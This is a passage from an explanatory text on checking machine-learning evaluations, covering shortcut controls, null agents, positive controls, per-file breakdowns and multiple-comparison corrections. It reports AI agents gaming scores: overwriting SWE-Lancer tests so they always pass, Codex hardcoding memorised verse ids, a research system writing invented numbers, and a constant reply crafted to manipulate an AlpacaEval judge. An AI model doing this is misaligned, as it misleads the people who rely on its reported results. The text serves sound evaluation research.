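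A mechanism can also contain an unintended shortcut. In 2025 Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues published a method that uses recordings of brain activity to identify the words a person is hearing. Their network receives a three-second window of the recording for each word and decodes all the words in a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found that decoding the words separately reduced accuracy from 22.3% to 9.5%. A researcher running an ordinary ablation would have attributed the difference to joint decoding and missed the timing shortcut.

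Joint decoding helped, but for the wrong reason. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap, and the overlap shows how long each word lasted. Duration helps identify words, since "the" is much shorter than most. When the researchers replaced the brain recordings with an artificial signal that was unrelated to the words but preserved the overlaps, accuracy was still 22.0%. With a separate artificial signal for each word, it fell to 5.8%. A network that received only the intervals between words reached 22.9%.

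The artificial signal replaced the brain activity, the supposed source of the information, but left the decoding method in place. Only this control exposed the shortcut. It can also show that a method does not rely on such a shortcut. When Jayalath and Parker Jones applied it to Brain2Qwerty, which decodes what people type, accuracy dropped from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the chance level of 3.45%.

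They also used a mismatch control on their own method, which decodes each word separately and uses a language model to choose a plausible sentence. With five recordings of each word, the method got 36.6% of words wrong. When the researchers passed real recordings through the decoder but assigned its outputs to the wrong words, the error rate rose to 88.3%. The language model alone got 73.8% wrong, so the recordings reduced the error rate by about 37 percentage points. Comparing against the mismatch control instead gives a reduction of 52 points, but that figure includes the harm from giving the language model wrong evidence.

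### Closing a suspected shortcut

The converse control leaves the mechanism on and removes the suspected shortcut. In the invented case, the team may suspect that the memory contains some of the test questions. It can replace those questions with others of the same kind and repeat the test. If the score stays near 70%, the gain does not depend on that leak. If it falls to 60%, the leak probably produced the gain. The team could not have learned this from the mechanism-disabled control, because a random lookup would have hidden the leaked answers too.

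Sim used this approach to check for one leak. In the code, each position could learn from its own update, which might have given the method an unfair advantage. Blocking this changed the loss from 1.977 to 1.978, so almost all of the gain remained. This rules out that leak as the explanation for the gain, but it doesn't rule out other leaks.

Removing a shortcut can also damage the legitimate mechanism. When Jayalath and Parker Jones tested the joint decoder on sentences without overlapping windows, its accuracy collapsed. The network had never seen such sentences, which could have explained the drop, so they retrained it without overlaps. Its accuracy partly recovered but was still no better than that of separate decoding. This result is not conclusive, because they built the new sentences from separate recordings, which also removed any real connection between the brain's responses to neighbouring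 words.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* used such comparisons in its audit of 2,385 attempts by AI agents on 15 benchmarks. In five cases, the researchers could compare the score obtained through a shortcut with a score obtained without it.

| Case | Shortcut | Comparison | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The scorer gave full marks to an empty submission | Scored again after checking that the submission was valid | 1.00 |
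| EdgeBench, scoring | A loophole in the scoring process | Scores reported by the benchmark's developers | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | Feedback revealed information about the target | Scores reported by the benchmark's developers | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | The order of the variables gave away which could cause which | Data without the revealing order | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent could find the paper containing the solution | Attempts that did not rely on the paper | 0.447 |

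An agent that does nothing would have exposed the first fault, but the causal discovery case needed a more specific test. The task was to infer from data which variables influence which others, and the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639 with it and 0.018 without it, so the shortcut accounted for 97% of the score.

The Frontier Science figure is less reliable. It is the difference between the average score of attempts that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the rest (0.403). The audit calls this a same-task comparison, but it may not have rerun the same attempts with the paper unavailable. If agents found papers more easily for the easier questions, some of the gap would reflect difficulty. The five cases also don't show how much shortcuts typically inflate scores, because the researchers could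 include only cases with a usable comparison.

### When the gain survives

If a gain remains after the mechanism is switched off, the mechanism was not needed for it. As with shuffled labels, this does not show that anyone cheated.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests a system that warns an AI agent when a tool returns a faulty result. To check whether the timing of the warnings matters, the paper compares the system with a placebo that gives the same warning, word for word, after a later result. Two models tried 57 tasks each. The first completed 12 without warnings, 16 with correctly timed warnings and 17 with the placebo. The second completed 14, 17 and 15, respectively.

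Correctly timed warnings added 0.88 percentage points over the placebo warnings, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14. The agents may have become more careful after any warning. Warning them after every result worked better still, adding 14.0 points for one model and 21.1 for the other. However, the placebo warning came at the next suitable result, so it may still have helped the agents notice the fault, which makes the control a weak test of whether timing matters.

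Sometimes only part of the gain remains when the mechanism is disabled. In Sim's paper on when a model should update, the mechanism to disable is the choice of moment. Sim's method reduced the smallest model's loss from 2.324 to 1.977, a 14.9% improvement. Updating at random moments, at about the same rate, reduced it to 2.017, which is 88% of that reduction. In this model, the improvement came mostly from updating and only slightly from choosing when to do it.

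A gain can also remain after a component is removed because another component does the same job. Suppose the team's system has both a memory and extra time to reason, and either one alone would raise the score from 60% to 70%. Removing either one then leaves the score at 70%, so both look useless. If the system needs both, removing either one lowers the score by ten points. Adding the two drops together would then attribute 20 points to components that raised the score by only ten. The team can distinguish these cases by testing the system with both components, with each one alone and with neither. The robot study did this with two features of its circuit, in addition to its sham.

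Redundancy is common inside language models. When researchers delete an important part, other parts often seem to take over its work. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which some neurons push against the important one all the time and push less when its signal weakens. If *E* is such a neuron's contribution to the right answer, they find that

*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ,

where *own* is the part that does not depend on the other neuron's dose λ, and γ is negative for a neuron that pushes back. Of the 81 candidates they tested in four models, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of those pushed back. Suppose a neuron adds 10 units to the right answer and another subtracts 2 in response. Deleting the first removes both effects and costs only 8 units. The ablation correctly measures the neuron's net effect but understates what it does directly.

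Liu and colleagues tested for interactions between components of their research system by removing them singly and together. The full system completed a paper on all ten topics. It also completed all ten without debates between agents, but only six without automatic repair of failed experiments, and four without either. They conclude that the components reinforce each other. The completion counts are consistent with this, since removing both components lost six papers and the separate losses total four, but a difference of two could easily be chance. Quality scores show almost no interaction. Removing debate lowered the score by 1.37 points and removing repair lowered it by 0.79, a total of 2.16, while removing both lowered it by 2.15. These scores are hard to interpret, however, because they cover only the papers that each version finished.

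Removing a third component, the check for invented numbers, raised the number of acceptable papers from three to five. But when the researchers read the five papers, they found that three contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

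## Scoring an agent that does nothing

A null agent tests the scorer, whereas shuffling labels or switching off a mechanism tests the method. The agent stops at once, or gives the same empty or fixed answer to every task, and the evaluators score it exactly as they would a real system. Since it solves nothing, any points it gets can be earned without solving the tasks.

The run takes almost no compute, and the right score is usually easy to predict. In the invented case, leaving all 1,000 questions blank should score 0%. If the questions offered four options, with the right answer equally often in each position, always choosing the first option should score 25%. A higher score means something is wrong with the scorer or the tasks.

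### Points for leaving things alone

τ-bench tests AI agents as customer-service staff for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes the two checks that decide a pass. The final database must match the one that a reference solution would have produced, and certain pieces of text must appear in what the agent told the customer.

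Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks because they are impossible on purpose. For example, when a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse. The reference solution changes nothing, so the scorer checks that the database is the same at the end as at the start. An agent that never looked at the ticket also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

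The empty agent's score of 38% means that it passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks. Its three-point lead over GPT-4o is well within the noise, but the 19 passes are not due to chance. Subtracting the empty agent's score would not correct for them, because it would give GPT-4o a score of −3%. Since the GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, it must have failed some of the tasks that the empty agent passed, perhaps by changing a booking it should have left alone. The impossible tasks are therefore useful for testing whether an agent that can act refrains when it should. But the scorer treats a considered refusal and inaction the same way. It could distinguish them if the tasks also required the agent to give the customer the correct reason.

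*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the retail part and found that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of its 115 tasks, or 4.3%. Those five tasks require neither a change to the database nor any particular text. The earlier figure of 6% corresponds to about seven tasks, and the difference may come from a different benchmark version or counting method.

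In the same recheck, the scorer otherwise worked correctly. It gave full marks to a recorded successful run, and zero when the researchers corrupted one of the run's database changes or made its answer wrong. Testing a scorer only with wrong answers can therefore miss a fault that testing it with no answer would reveal.

Zhu and colleagues report that an agent can also pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by reciting the entire database, because the scorer for those tasks only checks whether the reply contains a piece of text from the database.

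A benchmark can be designed so that an agent that does nothing passes no tasks. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands across 35 simulated services, such as email and calendars. Its null agent sent one fixed, uninformative reply, used no tools and passed 0 of 397 tasks. Every reference solution uses at least three different tools, so doing nothing is never the right response. Null scores are still uncommon. By the researchers' own assessment, none of the five most similar benchmarks reports one.

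### Partial credit

A null agent that passes no tasks can still collect partial credit. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can configure software so that it runs reliably. Before releasing a task, Ding, Zhan and colleagues try three worthless submissions, all of which must fail: the original files unchanged, a mechanical transcription of the specification, and a minimal program that only responds when contacted. If a submission crashes the test, they count an error rather than a failure, because the zero would otherwise suggest that the test had correctly rejected the submission.

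The three worthless submissions pass none of the 136 released tasks, as the release rule guarantees. But the benchmark also gives a quarter of a point for each of four stages, so a program that builds and starts earns half a point before doing anything useful. The three submissions averaged between 0.22 and 0.44 on this scale, which makes the best model's average of 0.857 less impressive.

Zhang and colleagues found a more serious case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Its agents download trade records from an unreliable server, clean them and submit them with a log of the work. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. The scorer never compared the submitted records with the true ones. One of its checks compared the number of rows in the file with the number the agent had declared, so an empty file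 matched a declared count of zero.

The benchmark also needed a second null agent that removes only the language model. A fixed script with no model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for each of two leading models. The program around the model was retrying failed downloads, removing duplicates and submitting the result, which were the skills under test. When the researchers gave those jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

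### The admissibility rule

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn the null agent into a condition that a metric must meet before anyone reports it as a headline result. If *f* is the metric, then

*f*(null agent) + ε ≤ *f*(reference agent), with ε > 0.

The null agent must score at least ε below a reference agent. The team also forbids automatic tuning towards any metric that fails this rule, because the tuning could teach a system to do nothing.

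They adopted the rule after a failure of their own. Their agent translates Oracle database code into PostgreSQL code. When they scored an empty migration, with no translated code, it beat the agent on every headline metric they had published.

One of these metrics compared what the translated code printed with what the original printed. A common way to measure the similarity of two sequences is

similarity = 2*M*/*T*,

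where *M* is the number of matching items and *T* is the total number of items in both. If two programs print the same five lines, *M* is 5 and *T* is 10, so the similarity is 1. If both print nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which has no value, and the programmer has to choose one. The usual choice is 1, because two empty sequences are identical and identical sequences should have a similarity of 1.

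Giving two empty outputs a similarity of 1 is sensible for a single comparison but makes an average misleading. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code that the team examined. An empty migration also prints nothing, so it scores 1 on those 11 and 0 on the other nine, an average of 0.55. Suppose a real translation is correctly silent on eight of the 11, prints a stray message on the other three, which scores 0, and has an average similarity of 0.2 on the remaining nine. Its average is (8 + 9 × 0.2)/20, or 0.49, which is lower than the empty migration's. Averaging only over the nine pieces for which Oracle printed something would give the empty migration 0 and the real one 0.2.

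Another metric was the share of code that PostgreSQL accepted without an error. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the tables it mentions exist, and Grynets and colleagues estimate that about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing for this reason.

The rule is easy to pass if the reference agent is strong. On the airline tasks, τ-bench fails when the reference is the GPT-4o agent, because the null agent scores 38% and GPT-4o scores 35%. It passes comfortably when the reference is a perfect solution, even though the null agent still passes 19 tasks. A tiny margin ε would also admit a metric on which the reference barely beats the null agent. A team should choose the reference and ε in advance, and make ε larger than the noise.

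Two papers use stricter versions. *FDE-Bench* applies its rule to each task, so a single unearned pass is enough to reject the task. Zhang and colleagues require the correct answer to beat every worse submission, including invented data, by more than the smallest difference the scorer can register. ComtradeBench's original scorer would meet this condition for the empty file, which scores 0.648 against 0.987 for the correct records, but would fail it for the invented records, which score the same as the correct ones.

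### Submitting the correct answers

A null agent would also score zero if the scorer rejected everything. A positive control checks for this by submitting the correct answers, which should get full marks. If they get less, that score is the most that a system giving those answers could earn.

In the database project, the correct answers were PostgreSQL translations written by people. Only 35.9% of them loaded into an empty database on their own, and 40.3% loaded when the team also loaded the code they depended on. In total, 49.5% loaded in at least one of these two ways. The agent's translations loaded about six percentage points less often than the human ones, so most of the agent's shortfall from 100% also affects the human translations. After the team discounted the acceptances that proved nothing, the gap between agent and human shrank to less than half a point, which is within the noise.

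This control can expose errors in the answer key only if the scorer does more than compare answers with the key. If the key gives the capital of Australia as Sydney and the scorer only checks for a match, submitting the key scores 100%. The team found the faults in the human translations by running them. *FDE-Bench* also runs its reference solutions. All 136 now pass, but Ding and colleagues had to leave three tasks out of an earlier version until they repaired faulty solutions and checks.

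Testing a scorer with one correct answer may not be enough, because the scorer can accept the reference solution and reject other valid ones. Yang and colleagues describe a check that rejected a message postponing a software release because it contained the words "deploy tonight". *FDE-Bench* therefore has a second solution for each task, and according to its records, that solution passes on 132 of the 136 tasks.

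The correct answers should also reach the scorer by the same route as an agent's answers. In one ComtradeBench task, the agent had to submit 750 records in a single message. Each record takes about 54 tokens, and most models had a limit of 6,000 tokens, enough for about 111 records, or 15% of the total. The score was *F*₁, which for a submission without errors is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the share of records submitted. The highest possible score was therefore 0.26 for these models and 0.46 for models with a limit of 12,000 tokens. Passing the correct file straight to the scorer would have given a score of 1 and hidden the problem. The team found it by calculating the effect of the token limit, and excluded the task.

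A test that once passed the do-nothing control can later fail it. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its tasks depend on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because the sites had changed. The broken tasks lowered one leading agent's measured score by 28 percentage points.

### Faults that only one of the two controls finds

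Chen found a fault that testing with correct answers would not have revealed. τ-bench's scorer works out the expected result by running the reference solution in the same database that the agent used, and it did not restore the agent's version afterwards. This does not affect τ-bench's own program, which records the agent's result first. But Chen's program scored each run again after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

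The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions in a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent scored highest. A do-nothing agent scored the same way should have passed the database check on every task, which would have revealed the fault at once. The reference solution would not have revealed it, because that solution passes with or without the fault.

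Chen then planted seven kinds of fault in the scorer to see which of eight checks would detect them. One check submitted worthless runs, which either did nothing or recited the expected text without changing the database. For three kinds of fault, every other check missed at least one version that this one caught. In these, the scorer passed everything, ignored the database, or altered the data and failed to restore it. Detecting a scorer that was too strict about wording instead required submitting a correct answer with a different but acceptable spelling. None of the eight checks detected one planted fault, which suppressed the scorer's own error messages.

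### Points that take effort to steal

A null agent finds free points. It does not find points that a system has to work for, even if the work is cheating.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could list and overwrite the files in the archive without the password. By replacing each test with one that always passes, the agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. An agent that did nothing would not have revealed this loophole, because it would have left the tests alone and failed them. To find such loopholes, someone has to look for them or build an environment that detects their use.

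In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a "null model", which gave the same reply to every question, won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after an adjustment for length. In that benchmark, a language model judges which of two replies is better. The researchers had designed the constant reply to confuse the judge about its instructions, and had refined it by automated search. An empty reply would not have exposed the judge's vulnerability to this kind of manipulation.

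Agent benchmarks now rely less on language-model judges alone. *FDE-Bench* uses no such judge. *MultiVerse* does, but it also runs ordinary code to check the final state of the services. Human reviewers audited its judges on a sample of 100 final replies and agreed with the majority vote of three judgments on 92. In six of the eight disagreements, the judges passed replies that should have failed.

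*MultiVerse* also shows how a system can earn an undeserved pass on a test where the null agent scores zero. Some of its tasks leave out a detail that the agent is supposed to ask the user about. Yang and colleagues found 248 attempts that passed without asking. In 169 of them, the agent had picked one of several visible options, such as the more recently updated of two otherwise identical support tickets, and its usual preference happened to match the answer key. The agents had done the rest of the work, so no null agent could have revealed the problem. Changing the answer key to another option would have revealed it, because all 169 attempts would then have failed.

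## Breaking results down by example and by file

Undeserved points sometimes come from only a few examples, and the overall mean doesn't show which ones. A breakdown gives a separate score for each example or group of examples, such as the questions in one file or the patients at one hospital.

### The change in a mean

Let *wᵢ* be group *i*'s share of all the examples. If the group's own mean score changes by Δᵢ, the overall mean changes by

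Δ = Σ *wᵢ*Δᵢ.

Across ten files of equal size, an overall gain of two points can come from a two-point gain on every file or from a 20-point gain on one file and no change on the rest. If the gain comes from one file, the team should find out how that file differs from the others. Its answers may have leaked, or it may be the only file on the topic the new method was built for.

The same arithmetic can hide a real improvement. A ten-point gain in one file of fifty raises the mean by 0.2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions split evenly among the files, that is two more right answers, which nobody would notice, and the team might drop a method that works well on one kind of question. The team would need more questions of that kind to be sure the gain is real, because two extra right answers out of 20 could be luck.

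The choice of weights can determine whether a system seems to have improved. The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) defines the standard version as the total errors across all recordings divided by the total words spoken, so a long recording counts for more than a short one. The table shows an invented test with one long recording and one short one.

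| | Words | Errors before | Errors after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short recording | 100 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 20% |
| Long recording | 900 | 90 | 108 | 10% | 12% |
| All words together | 1,000 | 120 | 128 | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Average of the two recordings | | | | 20% | 16% |

The new system is four points better when every recording counts equally and 0.8 points worse when every word counts equally. Both figures are correct. A company whose customers each send one recording may prefer to weight by recording, while a broadcaster transcribing its archive may prefer to weight by word. The team should choose the weighting before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it likes.

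A classifier's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, also depends on whether it is calculated over all observations or averaged across classes. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model classifies 80 of 100 observations correctly. Its recall is 80.0% over all observations but 74.4% as an average of the three classes, because the model finds only half of the cases in one small class.

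The formula also assumes that both runs cover the same examples. If a system scores 70% on nine files and 20% on a tenth, its mean is 65%. If a new version crashes on the tenth file and the scoring program skips files without output, the mean rises to 70%, although no file's score has improved.

### Paired differences

A paired comparison sets each example's new score against its old one. Suppose that, out of *n* questions, *b* change from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong. Accuracy then changes by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

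√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The overall scores determine *b* − *c* but not *b* or *c*. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and the number it got right fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong initially, so the review corrected between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. Narrowing these ranges requires the individual answers or some rule about which answers the model could change.

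Pairing can also reveal a small change in a result that looked flat. In the invented case, a control scored 62% against a baseline of 60%, which counted as flat because the standard error was 2.2 points. That standard error is about right if the two sets of answers are unrelated, in which case about 248 questions would improve and 228 would get worse. But two versions of one model usually get many of the same questions right. If only 50 questions improved and 30 got worse, the standard error is 0.9 points and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the team has a small gain to explain.

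*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practical. It also gives a version for related groups of questions, such as several questions about one passage. Scores within a group tend to rise and fall together, so 50 questions about five passages carry less information than 50 questions about 50 passages.

Results on single examples are much noisier than the mean. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of the same models item by item, and found that Llama 3.1 was better than Llama 3 overall but worse at physics. Comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the items on which the model had reliably changed, and wrongly flagged 25% of the items on which it had not. For example, a model whose chance of getting a question right rises from 10% to 40% will often get it wrong both times.

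Averaging several results per question can make a difference between models easier to detect. In one comparison in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), two models differed by 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per question. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive saved copies of the model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

### Leaving out one file

A leave-one-file-out check recalculates the mean change without each file in turn. With *n* files of equal weight, leaving out file *j* gives

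(*n*Δ − Δⱼ) / (*n* − 1).

The ten files have a mean gain of two points, but leaving out the one that gained 20 lowers the mean to zero. Leaving out any other file raises it to 2.2. If every file had gained two points, the mean would stay at two whichever file was left out.

Many results pass this check. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranked training datasets by the average score of their models on 11 tasks, then repeated the ranking with each task left out in turn. The rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.900, and for six of the tasks, leaving one out did not change the order at all. Three datasets in the middle had scores so close that their order could depend on the choice of tasks.

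A harsher version looks for the examples whose removal changes the result most. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, a person had preferred a small model's reply to one from GPT-4-0125-preview, which took first place after the removal. The two leading models must have been almost tied, so this is a good reason not to treat first place as a finding, though it gives little reason to doubt the voting itself.

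*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean gain that depended on one task. An automated researcher usually judges an idea by the score of one program that implements it, and another program for the same idea might have scored differently. Ning and colleagues therefore had AI agents write several programs for each of four ideas on each of 18 classification tasks. They chose the idea with the best average over five programs and kept its best program. They then compared that program with twelve newly written programs for the same idea, using data that had not been used for the choice. The kept program's lead over the new ones is its premium.

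The more autonomous of two kinds of agent had an average premium of 0.33 percentage points among programs that a language model had judged faithful to their idea. One task accounted for 97% of the total, and without it the premium was 0.01 points.

Some fall was expected, because removing the most favourable task lowers the mean unless all the premiums are equal. With 18 equal premiums, the average would have stayed at 0.33. Even before the removal, the 95% interval, from −0.05 to 1.00, included zero. The result for that one task may be genuine, but it doesn't support a claim about tasks in general.

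When Ning and colleagues counted every program, faithful or not, the average premium was 0.45 points, and it stayed positive (0.14 to 0.48) whichever task they left out. Even by this count, however, the median task showed a premium of only 0.02 points.

### Memorised verses

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, describe a case in which the overall score was misleading twice, in opposite directions. They needed a program for an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an error-prone automatic transcript of a recording, the program has to identify the verses and divide the transcript between them, or reject the recording if it is not a recitation.

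The researchers left the programming to AI agents working in a loop. The agent changes the code, measures the score and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is a sum of errors, so lower is better:

score = detection error + splitting error + rejection error.

A program that rejects everything scores 2.

In the first study, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts on the same 258 recordings, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The average error was 0.0783 for Claude Code and 0.0071 for Codex, about a tenth as much.

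Answers written into the finished programs explain much of the difference. Each verse has a six-digit id, and the three Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41 of these ids, while the Claude Code programs contained none. One Codex program matched a particular garbled transcript directly to its verse. A few ids might have been legitimate constants, but most were memorised answers. This was easy to do because the agents were working on the same recordings that determined their score and each failure report included the correct ids, which the instructions didn't forbid them from using.

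Codex had also written good general code. All six programs used the same basic method. Claude Code stopped after about 13 experiments, and at that point Codex was already ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude Code's 0.062 to 0.088. Codex then continued, adding special cases for the remaining failures.

The answer key scored only about 0.008, because two recordings had inconsistent labels. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the key. Beating the key would normally be a strong hint of a hack, but Askarbekuly and colleagues point out that a program could do so legitimately by treating those two recordings differently.

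For the second study, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings to work on, held out the other 107, and wrote down their predictions in advance. They also removed the correct ids from the failure reports, told the agents about the held-out set, and isolated each run so that agents could not read each other's work. None of the new programs contained hardcoded ids.

| Run | Training score | Held-out detection and splitting | Held-out rejection | Held-out total |
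|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.088 | 0.5 | 0.588 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0 | 0.079 |

On the held-out recordings, Codex lost its tenfold lead and fell behind Claude Code, with an average total of 0.251 against 0.121 (lower is better). The whole deficit came from Codex accepting one recording that was not a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so accepting one added 0.5 to the total, about 26 times the most that a failure on a recitation could add. On detection and splitting alone, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121. Codex's general code had transferred better, which the researchers had not expected.

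The same weighting affects two of the paper's other findings. The researchers predicted that Codex would lose more between training and held-out recordings, and they report this as confirmed, with an average loss of 0.231 against 0.052. Without the missed rejection, Codex's loss is 0.065, barely above 0.052. They also report that the best agent-written program beat their existing hand-built one by an order of magnitude, with an error of 0.079 against 0.760. The hand-built program also failed on one of the two non-recitations. Leaving rejection out, the hand-built program's error is 0.26, so the new program has about a third of the error instead of a tenth.

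Accepting a recording that isn't a recitation is still a mistake, and the team should not just delete it from the results. The team needs more such recordings, because two are too few to show whether the program fails rarely or often.

The study also doesn't show which change stopped the memorising. Four things changed at once, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects, though their conclusion credits the paragraph that told the agents about the held-out set. Withholding the correct ids may have been enough on its own. Each agent had only three runs on one task, so the results are weak evidence of how Codex and Claude Code behave in general.

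### Boreal forests

Breaking results down can also matter when nobody has memorised anything. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn. The obvious remedy was a formula that lowers the predictions, but it can also lower them where fires are common, as in boreal forest.

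In one run the agent produced a more aggressive and a gentler version of this remedy.

| Version | Overall score | Change in boreal regions |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentle | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The overall score is a mean over all regions, and Srinivasan and Paragiri regard the difference of 0.0007 as noise. Since the aggressive version did much worse in the boreal regions, it must have made up the loss elsewhere. An agent choosing by the overall score would have kept the aggressive version, but a separate language model reviewed the regional results and chose the gentle one.

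The researchers did not show the agent how they had grouped the regions. This is a sensible precaution, because an agent that can see a breakdown of the results can optimise for that too.

The evidence is a single clean run, which Srinivasan and Paragiri present as an example, not an average. The choice also involves judging boreal forests to be more important than the regions where the aggressive version did better. Both versions scored within 0.006 of the original model, a difference too small to count as an improvement, so keeping the original would also have been reasonable.

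### Hidden groups in medical images

Srinivasan and Paragiri connect their result to "hidden stratification", a problem that medical researchers had already named. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* for data that contain unrecognised groups of cases. A model can perform much better on some of these groups than on others.

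The main example in "Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

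About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem. A hospital would want the model to find the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. One is to list the important groups beforehand and label them. Using this method, they found that a model detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the femur ("cervical" fractures) and 90.0% of subtle ones. The 90.0% figure is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures. The method also cannot find groups that nobody thought to list.

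Looking through the mistakes, as the radiologist did, can reveal unexpected groups, but somebody has to notice the pattern, and rare groups are easy to miss. The third way is to have a program cluster similar images and then compare the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the groups that mattered.

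### Differences that arise by chance

If a team slices its results in enough ways, some slice will look alarming by chance. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, recalls a famous example from a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, in which aspirin reduced deaths within a month from 11.8% to 9.4%. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign and picked out the signs with the worst results, aspirin appeared useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died with it and 147 without it. Among Capricorns, it appeared to halve the death rate.

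*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calculates that if 20 independent tests are run at the 5% level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Small groups make this worse. In the invented case, the 1,000 questions might come in 20 files of 50. If the two sets of answers are independent, the change in one file's score has a standard error of about ten points. Even with no real change, the largest gain among the 20 files will average about 18 points. A 20-point gain in one small file may therefore be due to chance.

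The first defence is to choose the groups before looking at the results. *meval* (2025), a set of tools for analysing performance by group, warns against choosing them afterwards. Peto would go further and take seriously only a single group, named in advance along with the expected direction of the difference. The boreal forest result comes close to this standard, because there was a physical reason to expect that lowering predictions would do harm there. The chest drain result falls short because the radiologist found it by studying errors in the same test set. A gap of 0.17 with such an obvious explanation is unlikely to be luck, but its size needs confirming on other X-rays.

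The second defence is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by that number, so with 20 files each p-value has to be 0.25% or lower. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Both keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) simulated tests on separate parts of a model's input range. As the number of parts grew, the rate of false alarms rose from 8.7% to 24.2% without a correction but stayed between 3.8% and 6.0% with Bonferroni.

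After correction for multiple comparisons, a file of 50 questions would have to change by about 30 points to count, so the team would miss most real problems of moderate size. Testing every combination of attributes, such as age with sex and hospital, can make the correction so strict that nothing passes. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. This suits a team that is listing files to inspect and can tolerate a few false alarms.

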